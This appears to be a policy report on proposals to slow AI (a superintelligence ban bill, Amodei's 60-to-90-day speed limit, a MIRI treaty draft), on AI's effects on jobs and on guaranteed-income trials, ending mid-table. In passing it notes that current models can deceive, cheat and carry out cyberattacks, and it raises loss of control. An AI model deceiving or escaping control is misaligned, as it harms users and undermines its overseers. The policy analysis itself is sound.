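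Nobody knows how long the pause would last. Creating a cabinet department and hiring its experts could take years, and a president who opposed the law could delay the process or approve weak rules to end the pause.

In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman object more broadly that the bill is an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech. Its ban on possession, for example, could apply to a student who downloads an open-weight model that turns out to have one of the six traits. Enforcing that ban would require the government to monitor what people keep on their own computers. A rule that applied only to large training runs would be much less intrusive.

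Thierer and Thielman also see a contradiction in Sanders's wider program, which would use AI companies' profits to fund public benefits. The more the government restricts AI, the less revenue there will be to share. Strict controls do conflict with an income program that depends on AI profits. The conflict matters less if a program relies on general taxes, or if controls prevent much of the job loss that would make the payments necessary.

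Marcus, who supports an AI agency, thinks the United States would fall behind if it alone imposed a permanent ban. He prefers wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, under which companies could build systems beyond the current frontier once they showed an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control those systems. That would turn the ban into a very demanding license. Companies would have a reason to invest in safety, and Congress wouldn't have to repeal a law before anyone could use a system that proved safe. But if no company can supply the required proof, the license would have the same effect as a ban.

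Some people who build AI support the bill as it is. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind software engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Casar has also since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could attract Republicans. The September bill uses that term once and doesn't define it, so the shorter bill would have to define where ordinary AI-assisted research ends, a problem Lorica raised.

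### Amodei's speed limit

In two autumn essays, Amodei proposed slowing AI without stopping it. In September he argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful AI from the weak models of the time. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger. His argument and Bostrom's model both depend on how quickly safety research reduces risk, but he gives no measurement of that rate.

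The November essay lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors do. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm.

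The newest idea is a speed limit, under which developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model that advances the frontier to help build its successor. People would study the new model during this time, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A simple calculation shows why the comparison is apt. Suppose a new model would make research r times as fast as the old model does. During a wait of W days, the company keeps working with the old model and completes W/r days' worth of the faster work. The wait therefore costs it W × (1 − 1/r) days:

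| Research speed with the new model | Time lost in a 60-day wait | Time lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait slows AI development only slightly while AI is just a useful assistant, but much more when each model greatly accelerates research. If a model could build its successor alone in a week, a 60-day wait would allow about five generations a year instead of 52. The lost time also adds up over several generations, which helps explain why Lifland projects a delay of months in automating office work.

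This works only if the company obeys the rule throughout its research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and exempts safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides what counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from other research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher.

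Critics who find the plan too weak mostly doubt its enforcement. Mowshowitz supports risk reports and audits but expects a determined company could satisfy the wording of such rules while ignoring their purpose. He also writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic also cited trade secrets when it kept much of METR's evidence about its research speed from the public. Lifland would prefer a pause.

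Other critics think the plan gives the state too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei, who thinks hard about controlling AI, gives no thought to controlling the officials who could stop it. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write the rules to suit themselves. A fixed wait leaves officials less discretion than a license does, although the power to extend the wait could restore that discretion. Because the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, it would slow the leaders more than the companies trying to catch up.

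### What Anthropic's own delay achieved

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei attributes the delay to work on security and alignment rather than to any incident. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, modeled the six-week training delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors haven't stopped. Google, for example, released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18.

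Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't verify when training starts. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, before it sold shares to the public. The writer accepts that the company did move the date, since a false statement in an investor filing carries legal risk. The delay may still be worthwhile if it prevents the theft of the new model or improves its behavior. But it did almost nothing to slow the whole field, which supports Amodei's argument that a law has to bind every leading company.

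Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the September plan in principle. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, so even if every company wants a shared slowdown, it may need legislation.

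### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

A control that binds only American companies leaves foreign ones free to continue. The most detailed proposal for covering both is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops dangerous AI progress until it can resume safely, and people could keep using existing AI in the meantime.

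The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. Its upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill and would rule out training anything like today's frontier models. Members would move AI chips into registered facilities, and the rules would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training, which would make the limits on computation useless.

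Because the parties wouldn't trust each other, the agreement relies on inspections, chip tracking, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections. Large data centers are fairly easy to find because they need enormous amounts of power and specialized chips from a few manufacturers. Research is much harder to monitor, since a few people can develop a better algorithm with little equipment. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that advances in AI could undermine it and that the political will does not yet exist.

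In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook". Later that month, however, the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Sharing information about accidents provides much less oversight than inspecting each other's data centers, but it would help officials learn whether the other side reports honestly.

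### Competition with China and open-weight models

Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. If China continued at full speed, a two-year American pause would erase that lead, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would erase part of it. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American progress might slow them too, though probably by less.

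Restricting chips could preserve more of the US lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei backs export controls, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorized distillation (training one model on another's answers). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* explains that a US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centers. This suggests chip controls can give the United States room for a modest slowdown. They also make Beijing less willing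 to cooperate, since Chinese state media already describe the slowdown as a way to lock in American dominance.

Open-weight models limit how well domestic controls work, even without a race between governments. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. If an American regulator blocked a model because it could break into hardened networks, attackers might be able to download a similar one from abroad about half a year later.

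That half-year would be useful mainly if defenders spent it repairing their systems. Biological attacks are harder to prepare for, because stockpiling vaccines or protective equipment usually takes longer than six months. In the case of loss of control, the first company to build an uncontrollable system could cause the disaster before anyone copied it. Controls on the few leading developers would therefore address the most immediate danger, but open-weight developers would need similar rules before they reached the same level.

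## What employment data show about AI and jobs

The case for a guaranteed income depends on AI destroying much more work than it creates. US employment data for the four years from ChatGPT's release to late 2026 show no general loss of jobs. But people in their early twenties have had growing trouble getting hired in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and economists disagree about how much of that trouble AI has caused.

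### The national figures

US unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though economists had expected them to add 90,000. So far in 2026, they have added an average of 70,000 jobs a month, compared with 9,700 in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024.

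Slow hiring has not raised unemployment because fewer people are looking for work. Baby boomers are retiring and the government has restricted immigration, so some economists think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the labor force shrank by about a million people in a year and that participation slipped to 61.8%. The number of people outside the labor force who wanted a job also fell in November, by 547,000 to 5.5 million, which makes it less likely that participation fell because people gave up looking.

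The AI boom is also creating jobs. Factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms added 95,000 between January and October, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* attributes part of the recovery to data center construction. Jobs tied to that construction will last only as long as it does, and few of them would suit unemployed programmers.

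National totals can hide a serious loss in a small group. In the payroll records that economists have studied most closely, people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI make up about 5% of workers. If a fifth of their jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by about 1%. The unemployment rate might not change if the affected graduates went back to school instead of looking for work.

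### Scoring how exposed a job is

Because nobody can observe what employment would have been without AI, researchers compare employment in occupations that AI could change greatly with employment in those it could hardly change, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Many studies of AI and jobs measure an occupation's exposure to AI with a score by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks that make up each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would also require additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with four equally important tasks that score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 would have an exposure of about 0.63, the average of the four.

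Such a score measures what AI could do, which may differ greatly from what people use it for. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic combined the Eloundou scores with records of how people use its Claude models at work. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but people were using Claude for only 33% of them. On the resulting measure, computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, and 30% of workers had a score of zero. The measure leaves out people who use other companies' models, so it probably understates the use of AI.

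Neither score shows whether AI will replace people or help them. An accountant who works twice as fast might lose their job or win more clients. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) compared employment in 2017–19 with employment in 2023–26. Jobs in the most exposed occupations grew by about 9%, while those in the least exposed shrank by about 3%. Men accounted for nearly all the difference. This is evidence against the idea that exposure generally destroys jobs, but some of the growth may have come before ChatGPT existed.

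### Payroll records of young workers

The most influential evidence of harm comes from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of different ages.

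Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

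Two details suggest how AI might be responsible. Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not lay off more of them. The losses occurred in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, with no similar pattern in occupations where they mostly use it as an assistant. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI may replace more easily than knowledge gained from practice.

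The main weakness of the 19% figure is that it may not hold for the whole country. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than average and have more jobs exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment at these firms grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, but only 2 points less in the Census Bureau's national survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights survey answers. The loss in white-collar industries is therefore fairly well supported, but the loss across all industries is probably smaller than 19%.

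The researchers also compared occupations within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm, such as losing a big customer. Summarizing the new version in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that these results point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how they do the analysis. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

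Other countries show a similar pattern. Employment of South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 94% of the loss came in industries highly exposed to AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*. People in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries. The falling number of young Koreans explains some of the total loss, but not why it was so concentrated in those industries. Goldman Sachs found that call center employment was below its past trend by 39% in the United States, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany.

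The evidence on wages is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found weaker real wage growth in highly exposed occupations but no detectable effect on employment. The job site Indeed found that advertised pay rose 5.7% more in exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release, but less than half of that premium remained when it compared jobs with the same title and seniority.

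### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share in the most vulnerable occupations should shrink. A co-author's article for Brookings reports that the shares were broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that there was no sudden upheaval before the second half of 2025. But shares across the whole workforce change slowly when firms only stop hiring beginners, so they are a poor test of the payroll study's findings.

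Anthropic looked for a rise in unemployment and found no significant difference between the quarter of workers most exposed to AI and those with no exposure. It estimates it could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result. Anthropic found no such fall for older workers. The company has an interest in how people see AI, but these results do not support its chief executive's warnings.

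In the most recent test, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined national survey data for June, July and August, when many new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment among 2026 graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that these graduates might face the highest unemployment in years. Counting those who wanted a job but were not looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

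The best data on which firms use AI, which exposure scores can't show, come from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff. They linked the answers to government records of each person's pay and hours. They then compared people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who had not, and did the same for workplaces.

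Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours in Denmark through December 2024, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had declined there too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This is the strongest evidence so far against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

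This evidence is weaker for 2026 because the data end before AI agents could do long tasks without help, and the payroll gap has widened since then. Comparing firms with and without chatbots also understates AI's effect if firms without them lose business to competitors that have them, or stop hiring trainees because they expect to automate that work soon.

### Other explanations for weak entry-level hiring

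Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, challenged the payroll study as soon as its first version appeared in August 2025. Interest rates had begun to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. A tax change in 2022 stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. Remote work made some junior jobs easier to move abroad and harder to learn.

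Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for features of each occupation. The table gives the shortfall in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth:

| Adjustment | Shortfall by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote or hybrid work | 15.2 points |
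| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, partly because the industries they hurt most, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. Earlier over-hiring and the tax change should have mattered mainly in technology, but the gap barely changed when the researchers left out computer occupations and shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms. Outsourcing can't fully explain the gap either, because even among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, those exposed to AI did worse.

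Education is harder to dismiss, because adjusting for it halves the gap. That could mean that something else has gone wrong for graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is best at the work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. We can't tell from the data which is right. The pandemic boom in exposed jobs is a weaker objection, because young workers in those jobs had already lost their relative gains by November 2022 and have kept falling behind.

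Three of the other studies account for other causes through the groups they compare. Humlum and Vestergaard compare people in the same occupation, so a rise in interest rates doesn't distort their results if it affects chatbot users and non-users equally. Fairlie and Wu compare new graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees, and they find some sign that remote work matters. Anthropic's comparison removes the effect of shocks that hit all workers equally, but it can't remove the effect of a slump limited to AI-exposed occupations. Yale's tracking doesn't separate causes.

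William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, attributed 2.9 points of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to a shortage of openings and 1.1 points to employers' growing demand for AI skills, according to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*. They measured AI by the skills that job advertisements asked for, as Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* explains, so their estimate doesn't capture automation. If AI also led employers to advertise fewer jobs, the 1.1 points would understate AI's effect.

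AI is probably one cause of weak entry-level hiring, since the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked and appears where AI automates tasks. The size of its effect is still unknown.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

American employers cited AI for 116,175 of the job cuts they announced from January to August 2026, about 22% of the total and more than twice as many as in all of 2025. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* takes these figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In February the payments company Block said it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, because AI let smaller teams do more.

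These announcements show the reasons executives give. They can't show that AI now does the work, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales or over-hiring, and a company may cut staff to pay for AI that doesn't yet replace anyone. Stronger evidence would be a company that kept its output steady for a year or two with fewer people, without rehiring or outsourcing. Meta planned much smaller teams supported by AI but scaled back parts of the plan over concerns about productivity, reliability and security.

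The announced cuts are also small, at less than 0.1% of the labor force, and they can't include the people a company never hired, who account for most of the gap in the payroll data. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses a better source, state records of unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this work as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California. But new graduates generally can't claim unemployment insurance without a work history, so these records also miss most people who never got a first job.

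### What happened when machines replaced farm workers

People have predicted mass unemployment from machines before and been wrong. The share of American workers in agriculture fell from about 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, as the economist David Autor notes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Cheaper food left people with money for other things, and other industries hired the workers that farms no longer needed. Autor and colleagues estimate in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

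This history shows that the amount of work is not fixed, but it gives less reason for confidence about the transition. Agriculture's share of employment fell by about 0.4 points a year, slowly enough that many farmers could finish their careers while their children found other work. Productivity gains can also take a long time to reach workers. In Britain, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, according to Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009).

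Former farm workers could also move to factory and office jobs that tractors could not do, whereas AI may be able to do the new jobs too. In early evidence from the Danish survey, about 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI, and the share was 17% where employers promoted it. These tasks included checking AI's output and fitting it into existing work. So AI is creating work for people, as earlier technologies did, but better AI may need less checking.

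### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

Some economists, including Bourne at the Cato Institute, expect people to have work even if AI becomes better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in one hour an AI chip can do as much medical research as a person does in 1,000 hours, but only as much bookkeeping as a person does in 60. The chip is better at both, but if chips are scarce, using one for bookkeeping means giving up a great deal of research, so it makes sense to leave the bookkeeping to people.

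The argument is sound, but it says nothing about how much the bookkeeper earns. One minute of the chip's time replaces an hour of the bookkeeper's work, so nobody has a financial reason to pay the bookkeeper more than that minute costs:

| Price of an hour of chip time | Most an employer would pay for an hour of bookkeeping |
|---|---|
| $2 | 3 cents |
| $60 | $1 |
| $900 | $15 |

A bookkeeper competing with AI earns a decent wage only if chips remain very scarce compared with the valuable work they could do. As companies build more chips or make AI more efficient, the most the bookkeeper can earn falls. Cheap AI would also lower many prices, so a dollar would buy more. But it would not create more land, and data centers would compete with households for electricity.

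In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, which tractors first made less important and then eliminated. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Some of the displaced animals could still do useful work, but not enough to cover the cost of feeding them.

The comparison with horses exaggerates the danger in one respect, because people often want other people as carers, teachers or performers, whereas customers didn't care whether a horse pulled the plow. Those jobs could continue to pay well, unless so many displaced workers competed for them that wages fell. Comparative advantage therefore gives good reason to think people will still have work, but it is a weak argument against an income floor. This whole discussion concerns a possible future, since AI in 2026 still does many jobs badly or not at all.

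### Payments, preparation or better measurement

With unemployment at 4%, the data don't justify regular payments to everyone now, because most of the money would go to people who have lost nothing to AI. The people most likely to have been harmed are in their early twenties and need a way into a career. Subsidized first jobs or apprenticeships would help them more than a general payment, particularly if experience is the hardest thing for AI to replace.

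Action may also be needed before the employment totals change. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, says in Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) that the effects so far have "very little predictive power" for the next 5 to 15 years. He expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades, though he thinks most of those affected will find new work. In one scenario he studied with two colleagues, 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated about 1.5 to 2 million US jobs in total between 2000 and 2007.

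AI may have had little effect on employment so far partly because companies use it poorly. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School says that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed and that many employees have had no formal training. He expects this to change as cheaper and more specialized agents arrive. If he is right, job losses could speed up without any new breakthrough in AI, which is a reason to prepare income support before large losses appear in the employment data.

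Anthropic's method could detect a rise of one percentage point, or roughly 400,000 people, in unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI. That would give a government enough warning to help most of those who would lose their jobs in a larger wave of job losses. A single monthly figure is much less reliable. In early December the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, so a payment that depended on one month's number could easily start or stop by mistake.

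Better measurement would cost little compared with any income program. The national household survey is too small to track young people by occupation, and ADP's payroll records cover only its clients. Employers already report each worker's wages to their state for unemployment insurance, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. Adding it would let officials track hiring in jobs exposed to AI across the whole economy. They should watch employment among experienced workers in those jobs most closely, because a fall would mean that AI had begun to displace people with established careers. ADP's records had not shown this by June 2026.

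## Experiments with regular cash payments

Critics of guaranteed income worry that recipients will work less. Supporters expect it to improve health and free people to study, find a better job or start a business. Researchers have tested these predictions by paying people every month, usually for a year or more, and comparing them with similar people who received little or nothing.

### What a cash trial can measure

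In a randomized trial, a lottery decides which participants get the payments and which form the control group. This makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including health and ambition, and a recession or pandemic affects both. If recipients later work fewer hours than the control group, the payments probably caused the difference.

Cash payments can reduce work in two ways. People with more money can afford more free time, which economists call an income effect. Many welfare benefits also shrink as earnings rise, so an extra hour of work brings in less, which creates a substitution effect. A payment that stays the same whatever people earn has only the income effect.

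Many American trials are too small to measure either effect well. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 were randomized trials with published employment results. The typical trial had about 150 recipients and a control group of 175. If about half the people in each group have jobs, chance alone could produce a difference in employment of up to 11 percentage points in either direction.

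On average, payments raised employment by 0.8 points across the 30 trials but lowered it by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients. The larger trials deserve more weight, though a large trial can still give biased results. A Los Angeles pilot paid 3,202 people but lost track of 55% of its participants, and those who kept answering surveys may have differed from those who stopped.

### The OpenResearch study in Texas and Illinois

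The best American evidence comes from a trial that Sam Altman helped fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on its 3,000 participants, who were aged 21 to 40, lived in the regions around Dallas and Chicago, and had household incomes that had averaged about $29,900. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 participants received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 received $50. At least 96% answered each of the two main follow-up surveys, and the researchers also used earnings records that employers file with the states.

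In the latest version of the paper, from September 2025, the larger payment had these effects:

- Employment was 3.9 percentage points lower than in the control group.
- Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, a fall of about 5%, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.
- Recipients' own income, leaving out the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their households' income was about $3,300 lower.

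Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group. Their households lost about 29 cents of other income for each extra dollar, which left them roughly $8,100 a year better off.

The payments fairly clearly reduced employment, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. An earlier version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* reported smaller effects than the current one, with employment falling by 2.0 percentage points and individual income by $1,500. The estimated fall in employment also depends on the data. It is 2.2 points using only surveys and 6.6 points using only employers' records.

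Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not spend more time on childcare or exercise, and they did not find better jobs. The researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the number who started one did not rise significantly. People in their twenties may have studied more, though that result could be due to chance.

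The effects on health were mostly temporary. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found large improvements in stress and food security in the first year, but the mental health gains had disappeared by the second year and the food security gains by the end of the trial. Recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and used hospitals more, but their physical health did not improve even slightly. Three years is a short time to detect health changes in people with an average age of 30, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of a lifelong income. The first-year gains also came during the Covid-19 pandemic, when extra money may have been unusually helpful.

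### Germany's three-year pilot

A German trial found a similar change in working hours but much better results for wellbeing. From 2021 to 2024, the nonprofit Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 people €1,200 a month, with another 1,580 in the control group. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had low to middle incomes. The payments raised recipients' household incomes by 46% to 110%.

Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found no change in employment and a fall of about 1.3 hours in the working week. With so few recipients, the data are compatible with a change in employment of up to five percentage points in either direction, which includes the 3.9-point fall in the American trial. The employment result therefore doesn't clearly conflict with the American one, and it doesn't prove that a basic income doesn't make people quit, although supporters often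 cite it as proof.

Studies of regular cash payments differ in their findings on wellbeing. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a combined index of mental health, purpose in life and life satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations relative to the control group, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 65th percentile. Eighteen months after the last payment, the gain was still 0.36. Recipients had saved about a third of the money, spent more time with friends and slept longer, and the researchers suggest that these changes outlasted the income.

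Bohmann and colleagues think the American payments did less for wellbeing because they went to households with three people on average, whereas each German recipient had full control of the money. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. These explanations are plausible, but the trials differed in too many ways to test any one of them.

The German gains may also be somewhat exaggerated. More than two million people had applied, the outcomes were self-reported, and everyone knew whether they had won. Part of the gap in life satisfaction and purpose arose because the control group's scores fell, though the researchers doubt that disappointment at not winning explains the fall.

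### Finland's trial with unemployed people

In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people a basic income of €560 a month in place of a minimum unemployment benefit of the same size. Recipients could keep the money if they found a job, and they no longer had to prove that they were looking for one.

The trial greatly increased the reward for working. The share of full-time pay that a person would lose to taxes and withdrawn benefits fell by 23 percentage points. Yet *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) found no significant change in the number of days people worked in the first year. The VATT Institute for Economic Research, where two of the researchers worked, says that the trial improved incentives more than any realistic national policy could.

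In the second year of Finland's basic income experiment, recipients worked six more days than the control group, according to the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results*. But the government had meanwhile introduced new penalties for unemployed people who did too little to find work, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the basic income. Recipients also reported better wellbeing in a survey, according to *Basic income experiment*, a page from Kela, the Finnish benefits agency.

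In the Finnish experiment, removing the duty to look for work did not make people work less, and letting them keep the payment when they found work did not get many more of them into jobs. This suggests that benefit rules were not the main reason they were unemployed. Better incentives would probably do even less for people whose skills employers no longer want.

### Kenya, Alaska and the negative income tax

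The longest trial is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly selected whole villages at random. It promised every adult in 44 villages about $22 a month for 12 years. Adults in 80 other villages got the same monthly amount for two years, and those in 71 more got about $500 at once. *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (2023), by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, reports that after about two years people were not working less overall, but many had moved from wage labor to their own businesses.

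People promised 12 years of payments expanded their businesses more than people promised two, although both groups had received about the same amount so far. Knowing that the income would continue probably made it easier to take risks. But these villagers lacked the money to buy stock or tools, which is a different problem from losing an office job to AI.

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an annual dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. There is no control group, so economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. Bernhard and colleagues cite the pair's 2022 finding that the dividend had no effect on employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

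Because the dividend covers a whole population, this comparison includes the jobs created when people spend the money locally, which most trials miss. Those jobs may offset any fall in the desire to work. But the payment is small. In 2019 it was $1,606, or about $134 a month, less than a seventh of what OpenResearch's recipients got. The comparison is good evidence that a modest universal payment does little harm to employment, but it is a weak guide to the effects of a payment that people could live on.

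Between 1968 and 1980, the US government ran its own trials of a negative income tax, which guarantees families a minimum income and withdraws part of it as they earn more. Philip Robins compared the four trials in 1985 and found that husbands worked about two weeks less a year, and wives and single mothers about three weeks less. Vivalt and colleagues warn that errors in the lotteries, dropouts and misreported income distorted those trials. Families had a reason to hide earnings, since reporting them reduced the payment. The first analyses suggested that payments broke up marriages, but the OpenResearch study found no effect on divorce.

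### Why the results differ

The programs differed in at least four ways that could affect work and wellbeing:

| Program | Size of payment | Existing benefits | Recipients | Promised length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | About 40% of household income | Mostly kept | Low-income adults under 41 | 3 years |
| Germany | 46% to 110% of household income | Not affected | Single adults under 41, nearly all working or studying | 3 years |
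| Finland | Same as the benefit it replaced | Partly replaced | Unemployed people | 2 years |
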